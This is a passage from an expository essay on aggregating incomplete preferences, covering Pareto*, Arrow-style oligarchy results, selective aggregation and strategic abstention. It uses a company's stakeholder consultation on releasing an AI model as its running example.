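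Kurata and Nakamura also consider a weaker principle, Pareto Incomparability, under which the group leaves two options unranked if no stakeholder can compare them. It follows from applying Pareto\* in both directions, and it is enough to rule out a complete ranking when G+ has a benefit of 10.9. But it doesn't restrict how the group ranks other pairs. If all three stakeholders had Ana's ranking, the group could reverse it, putting H first, and still satisfy the principle.

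Risk makes it more likely that the company's actual options will produce three abstentions. Suppose G+ still has a benefit of 10.5, but there is a 15% chance that the vetting scheme for L will collapse and the model will be held back. If the stakeholders judge this gamble by its average benefit of 3.4 and average harm of 0.85, they prefer G+ to it only at weights below about 1.38, so once again none of them can rank the pair. A ranking that covers gambles as well as certain outcomes therefore has gaps even with the original four options.

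### An incomplete ranking that works

The company can satisfy both principles by averaging the three ranges. The lower ends, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.35, average 1.05. The upper ends, 1.5, 1.4 and 1.5, average about 1.47. The group ranks a pair only if every weight from 1.05 to 1.47 gives the same result. It leaves G+ and L unranked whether the benefit of G+ is 10.5 or 10.9, because the thresholds, 1.3 and 1.38, are both inside this range.

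This method always satisfies Pareto\*. If no one judges x at least as good as y, each stakeholder accepts some weight at which y scores higher. The difference between their scores changes linearly with the weight, so y also scores higher at the average of those three weights. That average is in the group's range, so the group cannot judge x at least as good as y. A similar argument shows that averaging satisfies the Pareto principle.

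The group ranks the original four options the same way Ana does, so the company still has to pick between G+ and L. Cleo's preference for L moved the group's range upwards, but not far enough to rank the two.

### Circles in a complete ranking

A complete ranking can fail even when somebody can rank every pair in question. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (Sakamoto 2024) studies a seemingly harmless rule. If everyone except one person prefers x to y, and that person does not prefer y, the group ranks x higher. When that person abstains, no one judges y at least as good as x, so any complete ranking that obeys Pareto\* must follow the rule.

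In one of Sakamoto's examples, three gifted people could each become a scholar, an artisan or an artist. None of them can rank one career against another, but within a career they prefer grade A+ to A, and A to A−. A group has to rank six ways of assigning careers:

| Assignment | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scholar, A | Artisan, A+ | Artist, A− |
| 2 | Scholar, A− | Artisan, A | Scholar, A+ |
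| 3 | Artist, A+ | Artisan, A− | Scholar, A |
| 4 | Artist, A | Artist, A+ | Scholar, A− |
| 5 | Artist, A− | Artist, A | Artist, A+ |
| 6 | Scholar, A+ | Artist, A− | Artist, A |

Two people have the same career in assignments 1 and 2 but lower grades in assignment 2, so they prefer assignment 1. The third has a different career in each and cannot compare the two assignments. The same pattern holds between each assignment and the next, and between assignment 6 and assignment 1. A complete ranking that obeyed Pareto\* would put 1 above 2, 2 above 3, and so on until it put 6 above 1. Every assignment would have another ranked above it, so the group would not even have a maximal option.

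An incomplete ranking avoids the circle. Under Pareto\*, the group cannot judge assignment 2 at least as good as assignment 1, but it can leave the two unranked. However, two people's clear preference then no longer produces a group ranking when the third person does not rank the options.

### Sets of utility functions

Averaging is one of many rules that satisfy Pareto\*. Kurata and Nakamura describe all such rules for people who compare gambles by expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of a gamble is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if each person has a single utility function, the group does too, and the group obeys the Pareto principle, then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones.

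Someone with an incomplete ranking has a set of utility functions instead, which works in the same way as Ana's range of weights. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, extended Harsanyi's result to such people, and Kurata and Nakamura proved a counterpart for Pareto\*. Call a choice of one utility function from each person's set a combination. Under some technical conditions, the two theorems are:

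- The group obeys the Pareto principle if and only if each of its utility functions is a weighted sum of some combination.
- The group obeys Pareto\* if and only if, for each combination, it has a utility function that is a weighted sum of that combination.

The weights on individuals cannot be negative or all zero, and they may differ from one combination to another. The theorem for Pareto\* also assumes that there are two outcomes that every utility function in every set ranks in the same strict order. G+ and G meet this condition.

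The first theorem limits what the group may add, and the second what it may leave out. If the group also scores outcomes as benefit minus w times harm, any weighted sum of stakeholders' scores has a w between the lowest and highest w among the scores combined. The theorems then determine which ranges of w the group may use. The table includes a third condition, Non-Reversal, which Kurata and Nakamura offer as a bare minimum. Under this condition, if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group does not judge y at least as good as x.

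| Condition | What the group's range of w must do |
|---|---|
| Non-Reversal | Include at least one weight strictly between 0.8 and 1.5 |
| Pareto | Stay within 0.8 to 1.5 |
| Pareto\* | Contain every weight from 1.35 to 1.4 |

All three stakeholders accept the weights from 1.35 to 1.4. A group that dropped some of these weights would violate Pareto\*. For example, if it used a range of 1.0 to 1.36, it would rank the improved G+, which has a benefit of 10.9, above L, although no stakeholder does.

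The Pareto principle alone would allow the group to discard every weight except 1.0. At the original benefit of 10.5, the group would then have a complete ranking with G+ first, even though no one judged G+ to be at least as good as L. Danan and colleagues note that, under their conditions, a group's ranking can be complete even when every individual's ranking is incomplete.

Kurata and Nakamura object that this lets a planner ignore views that everyone shares. If all three stakeholders had Ana's range of 0.8 to 1.5, the Pareto principle would still allow the group to adopt a single weight of 1.0. Under both principles, the group would have to use exactly Ana's range.

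The objection depends on what the sets represent. Danan and colleagues say the sets can represent people who are unable to rank some options, or people whose complete preferences an observer has only partly identified. In the second case, the company cannot rule out that someone judges G+ at least as good as L, so it has no agreement to respect, and it would be right to discard weights as it learned more. But if Ana has considered the pair and does not rank it, a company that settles on 1.0 for her replaces her judgement with its own.

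The theorem also implies that more disagreement can make a complete ranking possible. Suppose Cleo's range began at 1.42 instead of 1.35. Ben's range ends at 1.4, so there would be no weight that all three accept, and for any pair, at least one of Ben and Cleo could rank it. The group could then adopt a single weight of 1.41, rank everything and still satisfy both principles, even though neither Ben nor Cleo accepts that weight.

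A stronger condition would apply even when only one person abstains. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, suggest that if one person cannot compare x with y, the group should not judge x at least as good as y, even if everyone else does. Suppose the benefit of G+ is 8.5, so that Ben and Cleo prefer L and only Ana abstains. This condition would stop the group from judging L at least as good as G+, and Pareto\* would stop it from judging G+ at least as good as L, so the group would have to leave the pair unranked.

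Averaging does not satisfy this condition. The threshold is now 0.9 and the averaged range starts at 1.05, so the group ranks L higher. To comply, the group would have to extend its range down to 0.8, the lower end of Ana's range. Her abstention would then work much like a veto, cancelling two people's considered preferences. That is harder to defend than respecting a gap that everyone shares.

### When people are unsure of the facts

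So far, the stakeholders' ranges have represented uncertainty about values. People may also leave options unranked because they do not know how likely the outcomes are. In a model by the economist Truman Bewley, each person has one utility function and a set of probabilities that she finds plausible. She judges x at least as good as y only if x's expected utility is at least as high as y's under every probability in the set.

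Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, show that Pareto\* causes trouble here. Two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare the status quo with a reform. The status quo gives both a utility of 0. The reform depends on which of two states of the world occurs:

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 30 | −70 |
| Bob's utility | −70 | 30 |

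Ann and Bob both think that the probability of state A, p, could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The reform's expected utility is 100p − 70 for Ann and 30 − 100p for Bob. As p rises from 0.2 to 0.8, it rises from −50 to 10 for Ann and falls from 10 to −50 for Bob. Neither can rank the two policies, so neither judges the status quo at least as good as the reform. Under Pareto\*, the group must not make that judgement either.

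But if the group adds the two utilities, the reform scores −40 whatever the value of p. The group would then always rank the status quo above the reform, which Pareto\* forbids.

Ann and Bob agree, but their reasons depend on incompatible probabilities. Ann has a reason to keep the reform under consideration only if p is above 0.7, and Bob has one only if p is below 0.3. Economists call this spurious unanimity, where people reach the same verdict because their differences in taste and belief cancel out. It usually arises when people hold different beliefs, but Ann and Bob have the same set of beliefs.

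The same could happen in a consultation about releasing a model. A firm that sells security software and a firm that runs online shops might both decline to say that holding the model back is at least as good as releasing it. The first may be thinking of the extra business it would get if attacks rose, and the second of the money it would save if they fell.

Giving Ann and Bob unequal weight does not solve the problem. If Ann counted ten times as much as Bob, the group would no longer judge the status quo better than this reform at every probability. But the problem would return with another reform that left Ann's payoffs unchanged and made Bob's ten times larger, at −700 and 300. The weighted sum would be −400 whatever the value of p, so the group would judge the status quo better even though neither Ann nor Bob can rank the two options. The group can avoid every such case only by giving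 one of them no weight.

Kurata and Nakamura prove this in general, assuming that each person has a preference between some pair of outcomes that leaves everyone else indifferent. A group that obeys Pareto\* can count the tastes of several people only if they all hold the same single probability for every event. Otherwise, it can count only one person's tastes, and must treat every probability that this person finds plausible as plausible too. So if someone finds more than one probability plausible for an event, their tastes can count only if nobody else's do.

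The ordinary Pareto principle is less severe. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) shows that a group can obey it and take everyone's tastes into account as long as there is at least one probability that they all find plausible. Ann and Bob meet this condition. If people's sets of plausible probabilities do not overlap, the group cannot obey even this principle without ignoring someone's tastes. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds that the principle remains hard to satisfy without ignoring someone, even when the group's ranking can reflect people's beliefs flexibly.

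The problem did not arise for Ana, Ben and Cleo because the group could combine a different weight from each of them into one score. In Bewley's model, the group cannot combine Ann's reason at p = 0.8 with Bob's reason at p = 0.2 in this way, because each expected utility it calculates must use the same probability for both of them.

### Agreement among people with the same tastes

Kurata and Nakamura avoid the problem by restricting Pareto\* to options whose possible outcomes everyone values in the same way. This common-taste version does not apply to the first reform, because Ann and Bob have opposed interests in it.

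Suppose instead that the reform gives each of them 30 in state A and −70 in state B, so it is worthwhile if p is at least 0.7. Ann thinks p is between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob thinks it is between 0.2 and 0.3. Ann cannot rank the policies, and Bob prefers the status quo. Neither judges the reform to be at least as good as the status quo, so the group must not judge it to be either.

The group could break this rule if it followed only the common-taste version of the ordinary Pareto principle, which Danan and colleagues proposed. That version allows any probability between the lowest and highest that anyone finds plausible, here 0.2 to 0.8, so the group could settle on 0.8 alone and prefer the reform. Common-taste Pareto\* requires that, whenever we take one plausible probability from each person, the group includes some weighted average of them. If we take 0.6 from Ann and 0.3 from Bob, the group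 must include a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, and the reform is worse than the status quo at every probability in that range.

An example from Danan and colleagues shows how the principles differ. The European Commission is evaluating a climate policy. The French government thinks the probability of 4°C of warming under this policy is between 10% and 50%, and the British government thinks it is between 40% and 60%. In a second version of the example, the French range is 10% to 30%, so the ranges no longer overlap.

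| Principle | French range 10–50% | French range 10–30% |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | The Commission must stay within 40–50% | It cannot count both governments' tastes |
| Common-taste Pareto | It must stay within 10–60% | It must stay within 10–60% |
| Common-taste Pareto\* | It must include all of 40–50% | It must include a probability from 30% to 40% |

The Commission can satisfy both common-taste principles in either version. It could average the two ranges, which gives 25–55% in the first version and 25–45% in the second, or use the whole span of 10–60%. Markus Brunnermeier and colleagues proposed a similar approach in 2014 for people whose beliefs may be biased. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) explains that their criterion can leave some policies unranked, because a planner may prefer one policy to another only if the first is better under every plausible belief.

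In the second version, the Commission could also get a complete ranking by adopting a single estimate of 35%. It cannot do this in the first version, because it must keep every probability that both governments accept. As with Ben and Cleo's weights, a complete ranking is possible when the ranges are far apart but not when they share more than one value.

Restricting the principle to people with identical tastes may seem too narrow, since stakeholders rarely value every outcome alike. Kurata and Nakamura therefore describe another version, in which an agreement counts only if it holds when people use one another's probabilities. In the first reform, Ann's expected utility is −50 if she uses Bob's favourite probability of 0.2, so she would no longer support the change and the agreement doesn't count. If two people's interests differed only slightly, they could still agree after exchanging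 probabilities, and the group would have to respect their agreement. This version leads to the same rules for combining beliefs as the common-taste version.

When several stakeholders decline to endorse a policy, a company could check their reasons by asking each of them which forecast would make the policy worse than the alternative. The group should take their agreement seriously if they all name the same forecast, but not if the security firm names rising attacks and the shops name falling ones.

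### Whether an abstention will last

Kurata and Nakamura describe people who abstain as unsure of their tastes or lacking confidence in a comparison. This seems to fit Ben, whose incompleteness is tentative, better than Ana, whose incompleteness is assertive. But their models do not distinguish the two kinds of incompleteness, because they represent each person as a set of utilities or probabilities and do not include whether she expects the set to shrink.

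The difference affects how strong the case for Pareto\* is. If all three stakeholders denied, as Ana does, that either option is at least as good as the other, any complete ranking would contradict something they all believed. If all three expected to find an answer, as Ben does, a complete ranking would be a guess at that answer, possibly a bad one, but it would not contradict a settled judgement.

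A group whose members are like Ben can still follow Pareto\*, as long as it treats the ranking as provisional. For example, none of the three can rank the improved G+ against L. If evidence narrows Ben's range to 1.0–1.15, he will prefer G+, while Ana and Cleo will still abstain. A complete ranking that obeys Pareto\* will then be possible, such as one with a single weight of 1.2, and it will have to put G+ above L. If all three were like Ana, they would expect no evidence to make a complete ranking possible.

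The models also cannot represent missing answers. If Ana and Ben had not returned their forms, it would be true that neither of them judged G+ at least as good as L. A company that applied Pareto\* here and insisted on a complete ranking would adopt Cleo's view and claim that nobody disagreed. The company should apply Pareto\* only to people who have compared the two options.

Even then, the theorems do not show how to treat Ana and Ben differently within the same group. A company could wait for Ben's evidence and treat Ana's abstention as final, but it would need a separate rule for that. It could also record its stakeholders' views in an incomplete ranking and use a complete one only to decide what to do.

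## Who gains power when the group ranking may be incomplete?

If the group ranking may be incomplete, one stakeholder may be able to stop the group from ranking anything, whereas requiring a complete ranking may let one stakeholder decide everything.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow published the central result in 1951. To see the problem he addressed, suppose three new stakeholders each rank all four options:

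| Stakeholder | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | G+ | G | L | H |
| Eva | L | H | G+ | G |
| Finn | H | G+ | G | L |

Finn puts limited release last because he would rather either everyone or no one had the model. If the three vote on each pair, G+ beats L, L beats H, and H beats G+, each by two votes to one, so every option loses to one of the others.

Arrow asked whether any ranking rule could avoid this. Holliday and Kelley (2022), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, state his conditions:

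- **Any rankings:** the rule works for every combination of complete, transitive rankings that the stakeholders might submit.
- **A full result:** the group ranking is also complete and transitive.
- **Agreement:** if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how the group ranks x and y depends only on how the stakeholders rank x and y, and not on where they place other options.

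With three or more options, every rule that meets all four conditions has a dictator, a stakeholder whose strict preferences the group copies no matter what the others prefer.

The theorem doesn't apply to the averaging rule in the previous section because that rule uses the stakeholders' weights as well as their rankings. Averaging assumes that a weight of 1.2 means the same thing on every form. Dev, Eva and Finn submitted only rankings, so the group has no weights to average.

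### From a dictator to an oligarchy

John Weymark (1984) studied what happens if the group ranking must be transitive but need not be complete. As Eisermann (2018), in *Arrovian Juntas*, recounts, Weymark found that an oligarchy takes the dictator's place. An oligarchy is a set of stakeholders with two powers:

- If all its members strictly prefer x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- If any member strictly prefers x to y, the group does not judge y at least as good as x.

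A dictator is therefore an oligarchy of one. In a larger oligarchy, no member can impose a ranking alone, but each has a veto.

*Graph Aggregation* contains a short proof. It assumes that whether the group judges x at least as good as y depends only on which stakeholders make that judgement. Call a set of stakeholders "winning" if the group makes a judgement whenever exactly those people make it. The proof has four steps:

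1. Because the group ranking is transitive, a set that wins on one pair wins on every pair.
2. If two sets win, the people who belong to both also win. Suppose Dev and Finn form a winning set, and so do Dev and Eva. In the table, exactly Dev and Finn judge G+ at least as good as L, and exactly Dev and Eva judge L at least as good as H. The group makes both judgements, so transitivity commits it to judging G+ at least as good as H. Only Dev thinks so, which means that Dev wins alone.
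3. A winning set still wins if more people join it.
4. By the second step, the people who belong to every winning set also form a winning set. This set cannot be empty, because the proof assumes a condition called groundedness, under which the group never makes a judgement that no one makes. Its members are the oligarchy, and the group can make no judgement without all of them.

The second step also explains why majority voting fails. Any two of the three stakeholders form a majority, so a transitive majority ranking would have to let Dev win alone.

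If the group ranking must be complete, the oligarchy has only one member. Suppose some stakeholders judge only that x is at least as good as y, and all the others judge only the reverse. A complete ranking must include one of these judgements, so one side must be a winning set. By the second step, whenever we split a winning set of two or more people in two, one part is also a winning set. Repeating this leaves a winning set of one person, the dictator.

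Eisermann uses Arrow's version of independence, which lets the group take account of ties, and finds a wider variety of oligarchies. In one of his examples with three voters, if the first two agree, their preference decides the group's ranking. If the second is indifferent, the first decides alone, but if the first is indifferent, the second needs the third's support. In all other cases the options remain unranked. *Judgment Aggregation with Abstentions* (2013) proposes a rule based on a hierarchy of judges, in which both the judges and the group may abstain. The paper proves that the rule is weakly oligarchic but does not present this as a negative result.

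### When everyone has a veto

A company may not want to give only some stakeholders a veto. If its rule treats everyone alike, the oligarchy must include everyone, and the group ranks one option above another only when nobody objects. As a group, Dev, Eva and Finn would rank G+ above G and leave every other pair unranked.

Unanimous agreement becomes less likely as the group grows. If each stakeholder independently has a 95% chance of preferring the safeguard fund, the chance that they all prefer it is 86% in a group of three, 36% in a group of 20, and less than 1% in a group of 100. Holliday and Kelley think a rule that requires unanimity may be reasonable for some small committees but is impractical where conflicts are bound to arise.

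Giving up transitivity does not necessarily remove vetoes. Suppose the company requires only that strict preferences never run in a circle. Julian Blau and Rajat Deb showed in 1977 that vetoes remain if the rule also satisfies independence, treats all options alike and never counts extra support against an option. However the company divides its stakeholders into as many groups as there are options, at least one of these groups can block a ranking when its members agree. With four options and twelve stakeholders, some group of three will have a veto, and if there are only three or four stakeholders, some individual will.

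One rule avoids circles by requiring a large majority. With m options, it ranks x above y only if more than (m − 1)/m of the people who prefer one to the other prefer x. For four options this means more than 75%, or at least ten of twelve stakeholders. For 20 options it means more than 95%, so each of the twelve has a veto again.

### Calling disputed pairs ties

The Pareto-extension rule gives the group a complete ranking without a dictator. It ranks x at least as high as y unless everyone prefers y, so it ties every disputed pair. For Dev, Eva and Finn, it ranks G+ above G and ties all the other pairs.

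But this does not remove the vetoes. Dev and Finn both prefer G+ to L, and Eva alone prevents the group from ranking G+ higher. Her objection leaves the pair unranked under the unanimity rule and tied under the Pareto-extension rule. Neither rule would let G+ eliminate L even if 98 more people agreed with Dev and Finn.

The two labels can still lead a company to act differently afterwards. Holliday and Kelley point out that a group might deliberate further over an unranked pair but settle a tie with a random draw. If a company records Eva's objection as a tie, it may toss a coin when it should have asked her to explain.

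The Pareto-extension rule avoids Arrow's dictator because its ties are not transitive. Holliday and Kelley show that Arrow's conclusion holds even without completeness, as long as the group's strict preferences are negatively transitive. This means that if x is not better than y, and y is not better than z, then x is not better than z. Treating the unranked pairs as ties then produces a complete, transitive ranking, and Arrow's theorem applies to it.

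Ana's ranking is not negatively transitive, because G+ is better than G even though G+ is not better than L and L is not better than G. The small-improvement test checks for this pattern. If a group rules out the pattern in its own ranking and keeps Arrow's other conditions, it will have a dictator, even if that ranking has gaps.

### When stakeholders leave pairs unranked

Weymark assumed that the stakeholders had complete rankings. Eisermann extends the result to people like Ana, whose rankings are incomplete, and finds that a member of the oligarchy can stop the group from judging x at least as good as y by not making that judgement herself. An abstention therefore blocks more than a preference does. If everyone has a veto and Eva prefers L to G+, she stops the group from ranking G+ higher, but the group may still rank L higher. Ana does not rank the pair, so she stops the group from ranking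 either option higher.

A group that accepts Eisermann's conditions cannot keep the unanimity rule while ignoring abstentions, because he proves that each rule for complete rankings extends to incomplete ones in exactly one way. Ignoring abstentions can also make the group's ranking circular, as in Sakamoto's example of the three careers.

Rossi, Venable and Walsh, in *Aggregating preferences cannot be fair*, had hoped that incomplete rankings would allow a fairer rule. If 99 people prefer one option and one person prefers another, they ask, could a group follow the 99 and compensate the other person on a different pair? They prove that it cannot always do so under these conditions:

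- There are at least two stakeholders and three options.
- Each stakeholder may leave pairs unranked but places one option above all the others and one below all the others.
- The group ranking must also have a single top option or a single bottom option.
- The rule satisfies independence, can produce any permitted result, and never lowers an option because someone has raised it.

At least one stakeholder then has a veto, meaning that the group never ranks y above x when she prefers x. The theorem does not cover Ana, who puts H at the bottom but has no single option at the top. But it shows that a board cannot avoid the problem by asking for a winner instead of a full ranking. In 2009, the three researchers and Maria Silvia Pini returned to the problem of aggregating incomplete rankings.

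*Graph Aggregation* shows that even when strict rankings may be incomplete, a dictator returns if each stakeholder and the group must rank at least one pair. Suppose some people rank only x above y and all the others rank only y above x. The group has to adopt one of these two judgements, because no one has made any other. One side must therefore be a winning set, and the argument that reduces an oligarchy to one person applies again. A group that wants to avoid a dictator while keeping the other conditions must accept that its ranking will sometimes be empty.

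### Letting other options matter

Holliday and Kelley avoid both dictators and vetoes by relaxing independence. In their advantage-standard model, the advantage of x over y depends only on how people rank those two options. For example, it could be the number of people who prefer x minus the number who prefer y. The group ranks x above y only if this advantage exceeds a standard, which may depend on how people rank everything else.

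Suppose Eva moves H to the bottom, so that her ranking is L, G+, G, H. G+ still beats L by one vote, but the majority votes no longer run in a circle, and it seems reasonable for the group to follow them. In the original table, that win is part of a circle in which G+, L and H each beat one of the others, so the group has no good reason to favour G+. Arrow's independence condition would require the group to rank G+ and L the same way in both cases.

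Covering is one rule that fits the model. Under this rule, the group ranks x above y if a majority prefers x to y and every option that beats x by a majority also beats y. In the model, the standard is zero if every option that beats x also beats y. Otherwise it equals the number of stakeholders, which no advantage can exceed.

With Eva's new ranking, nothing beats G+, so the standard is zero and G+ ranks above L. The full group ranking is G+, G, L, H. Neither Eva's preference for L nor Finn's preference for H blocks this ranking. With Eva's original ranking, H beats G+ but not L, so the standard is three. The group then leaves G+ and L unranked against each other but still ranks G+ above G.

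The covering rule treats all stakeholders alike, always produces a transitive ranking and gives nobody a veto. A company can also draw up its shortlist in stages, for example by comparing the forms of general release first, without changing the final set. In exchange, the company has to accept gaps in the ranking, drop negative transitivity and let opinions about H affect how it ranks G+ and L. These opinions can create or remove a gap between G+ and L, but they cannot reverse their ranking.

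This solution works only if the group can leave some pairs of options unranked. Holliday and Kelley consider a stricter condition, under which a change in stakeholders' opinions about other options may turn a strict group preference into a tie but not into an unranked pair. With at least four options, any transitive rule that meets this condition and respects unanimous strict preferences must have an oligarchy whose members each hold a veto.

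Other rules that fit the model rank more pairs than the covering rule does. Ranked Pairs accepts majority preferences from the largest margin to the smallest and skips any that would complete a circle. Suppose G+ beats L by five votes, L beats H by three, and H beats G+ by one. Ranked Pairs ranks G+ above L and L above H and drops the last result, whereas the covering rule leaves all three options unranked. Under Ranked Pairs, strict preferences never run in a circle and nobody has a veto. But in the form that fits the model, those preferences need not be transitive, and here it does not rank G+ above H.

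The model assumes that every stakeholder has a complete ranking, so it does not specify how to count Ana's and Ben's abstentions. If the group counted only expressed preferences, L would beat G+ by one vote to none, and the covering rule would give the group the same ranking as Cleo's.

### Permitting some dissent

Another way to weaken individual vetoes is to let the group overrule a limited number of people. Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun (2025), in *Selective Preference Aggregation*, turn this idea into an algorithm. The user sets a permitted level of dissent, τ, which must be below one half, and the algorithm sorts the options into tiers. The group ranks options in different tiers but not options in the same tier. It works as follows:

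1. For every two options, count how many people judge x at least as good as y.
2. If their share is larger than τ, draw an arrow from x to y. Ranking y above x would overrule too many people.
3. Put options in the same tier if arrows lead from each of them to the other, directly or through other options.
4. Order the tiers by following the arrows between them.

A higher τ produces fewer arrows and fewer circles, so the algorithm can separate more options. In one example, five people rank options A, B, C and D. When τ is zero, the algorithm ranks A and B above C and D. If it may overrule one person on each pair, it also ranks A above B, and if it may overrule two, it ranks all four options.

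Kadekodi and colleagues tested the method on five sets of real preferences. The table shows the share of pairs that remained unranked.

| Data | People | Items | No dissent permitted | Lowest dissent above zero that gives at least two tiers | Dissent just under half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 100 | 7 | 100% | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| *Survivor* | 6 | 39 | 94.9% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Law schools | 5 | 20 | 40.5% | 36.8% | 4.2% |
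| Computer science departments | 5 | 175 | 100% | 98.9% | 95.5% |
| Sushi | 5,000 | 10 | 100% | 64.4% | 0% |

At the highest level of dissent, the method found a single top item in four of the five datasets but a complete ranking only for sushi. That ranking required a τ of 0.48, so it could overrule almost half of the people on some pairs. In the law school data, the method found two top schools, Stanford and Yale, while the standard methods found a single winner.

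The researchers also reversed 10% of the individual preferences in each dataset, repeating this 100 times. No pair changed order in any of the selective rankings. Four standard methods reversed up to 14–19% of pairs in the NBA data, and one reversed up to 45.8% in the law school data. The comparison favours selective rankings because they order fewer pairs that could be reversed, and a pair that falls into the same tier does not count as reversed.

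In another test, people rated 350 chatbot conversations as toxic or benign. The researchers combined the ratings of five people, trained a model on the result and compared its predictions with the ratings of 118 others. The average error was 39.9% with selective aggregation and 44.5% with a standard scoring method. But the researchers discarded every rating of "unsure" before combining the ratings, so the test provides little evidence about how to treat people who decline to judge.

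Tiers also cannot represent Ana's ranking. If L is unranked against both G+ and G, all three must share a tier, so the group cannot rank G+ above G. The algorithm treats a missing answer as a tie, which counts as dissent in both directions. If it treats Ana's and Ben's abstentions as ties too, it puts all three forms of release in one tier at every permitted value of τ. The group's ranking then omits the one improvement to general release that everyone supports. A company could avoid this by recording unanimous preferences separately.

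### Using an abstention to block change

Suppose the company's current policy is H, and the company keeps it unless the group ranks another option above it. A competitor whom the company consults wants the model to stay off the market. If every stakeholder has a veto, he can keep H in place by saying that L and H cannot be ranked.

He could achieve the same thing by saying that H is better. Under the unanimity rule, an open objection blocks L as well as an abstention does. If the group subtracts the votes against L from the votes for it, an open objection counts against L more than an abstention does. But abstaining looks neutral. The competitor does not have to explain why he thinks holding the model back is better, and the others cannot easily prove that he can rank the pair.

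A stakeholder can also gain by falsely saying that she cannot rank two options. Suppose the company applies the unanimity rule and draws lots among the options that the group ranks above H. If Cleo answers honestly, G+ and L both qualify, and her favourite, L, has a 50% chance of being chosen. If she says that she cannot rank G+ against H, only L qualifies, so it is certain to be chosen. G+ scores below H when the weight is above 1.75, so she only has to report a range of 1.35 to 1.8 instead of her true range of 1.35 to 1.5. Claiming that H is better than G+ would be harder to defend, because she would have to move her whole range above 1.75.

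Under other rules, stakeholders can gain from other kinds of dishonesty. Under the averaging rule, Cleo could report a range of 2.2 to 2.3 and raise the lower end of the group's range to 1.33. The group would then rank L above G+, which it would not do if she answered honestly. Under the covering rule, suppose Eva's true ranking is L, G+, G, H, so that G+ would win. If she pretends that H is her second choice, she creates a circle and leaves G+, L and H all maximal. A draw among them would give L, her favourite, a one in three chance, at the risk of getting H, her last choice.

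Changing the rule is unlikely to remove the problem entirely. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule picks one winner from complete rankings and at least three options can win, it either has a dictator or sometimes rewards a false ranking. Letting stakeholders leave pairs unranked does not remove the opportunity to gain from a false ranking, since some of them may still have complete rankings and could misreport them. The theorem does not apply directly to rules that only produce a set of maximal options. Rossi and colleagues observe that under the unanimity rule, one person can force the whole result by declaring all the options incomparable, although this does not make her a dictator in their sense.

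**Recording reasons** would make a false abstention harder to maintain. The company could ask the competitor which weights he accepts and check them against other choices. To leave L and H unranked, his range must include a weight of at least 4, so that four units of benefit may not make up for one unit of harm. If he readily ranks similar trade-offs in his own business, the company has grounds to question his answer. The best evidence for this remedy is indirect, because it comes from a study of sincere beliefs. Baron and Leshner found that people gave up some absolute statements after looking for counterexamples. A determined blocker could prepare a consistent story.

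**A quorum** would let an abstention block a ranking only if enough people shared it. Selective aggregation does something similar. With 20 stakeholders, two options and τ at 10%, two people cannot stop the group from following the other 18. The algorithm guarantees this however people behave. With more options, a few people can still matter if their answers complete a circle. The test in which researchers reversed 10% of the preferences offers only limited support, because it counted reversed rankings rather than the gaps a blocker wants to create. A quorum would also overrule Ana if she were the only person to abstain, even if she were sincere.

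**Changing the default** would reduce the reward for blocking. If an unranked pair leaves H in place, the competitor gets what he wants. If the company tosses a coin between L and H, he gets H half the time, so he still gains by blocking. If L is the default, he no longer gains, but someone who favours L then has a reason to block G+. Any default will favour someone, so the company should choose it before it knows who will object, and should not give a stakeholder who gains from the default sole power to keep it in place. This remedy is based on reasoning about incentives, and none of the work on incomplete rankings described here provides experimental support for it.

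## Does uncertainty about outcomes force a complete ranking?

Quorums, recorded reasons and carefully chosen defaults are worth the trouble only if some outcomes really cannot be ranked. One argument that all outcomes can be ranked starts from the fact that nobody knows exactly what a deployment policy will lead to. A company that chooses a policy is therefore choosing a lottery, which in decision theory means a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

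*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) raises a problem for incomplete rankings that requires only one choice and a fair coin, whereas money pumps require a series of choices. Because everyone knows the coin's probabilities, the problem does not come from imprecise probabilities or spurious unanimity. The 2025 revision is titled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*.

### Two people and one coin toss

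Let a be an artist's life, b a banker's life, and a+ the same artist's life with a slightly higher salary. Suppose a and b are incomparable, which is the paper's word for an unranked pair. a+ is better than a but still incomparable with b. Under each of two lotteries, one coin toss decides the lives of two people:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1, first person | a | b |
| Lottery 1, second person | b | a |
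| Lottery 2, first person | a+ | b |
| Lottery 2, second person | a+ | b |

Write (a, b) for the outcome in which the first person gets a and the second gets b. One line of reasoning compares the outcomes:

1. (a, b) and (a, a) differ only in the second person's life. Since a and b are incomparable, these two outcomes are too. In the same way, (a, b) and (b, a) are each incomparable with both (a, a) and (b, b).
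2. Small improvements do not settle how incomparable outcomes rank, so (a+, a+) is also incomparable with (a, b) and (b, a).
3. Neither outcome of Lottery 2 is therefore at least as good as either outcome of Lottery 1.
4. **Negative Dominance:** if no possible outcome of one lottery is at least as good as any possible outcome of another, the first lottery is not better than the second. So Lottery 2 is not better.

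The other line of reasoning is based on each person's chances. Lottery 1 gives both people a 50% chance of a and a 50% chance of b. Lottery 2 replaces a with a+, which is better for each of them. The second principle, **Personal Good**, applies when everyone has the same probability of existing under both lotteries. It says that one lottery is at least as good overall as another if, whatever life we take as a standard, it gives every person at least as high a chance of a life that meets that standard. If it also gives someone a higher chance for some standard, it is better overall. By this principle, Lottery 2 is better than Lottery 1.

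The two conclusions contradict each other. Tarsney and colleagues infer that a and b were not incomparable after all.

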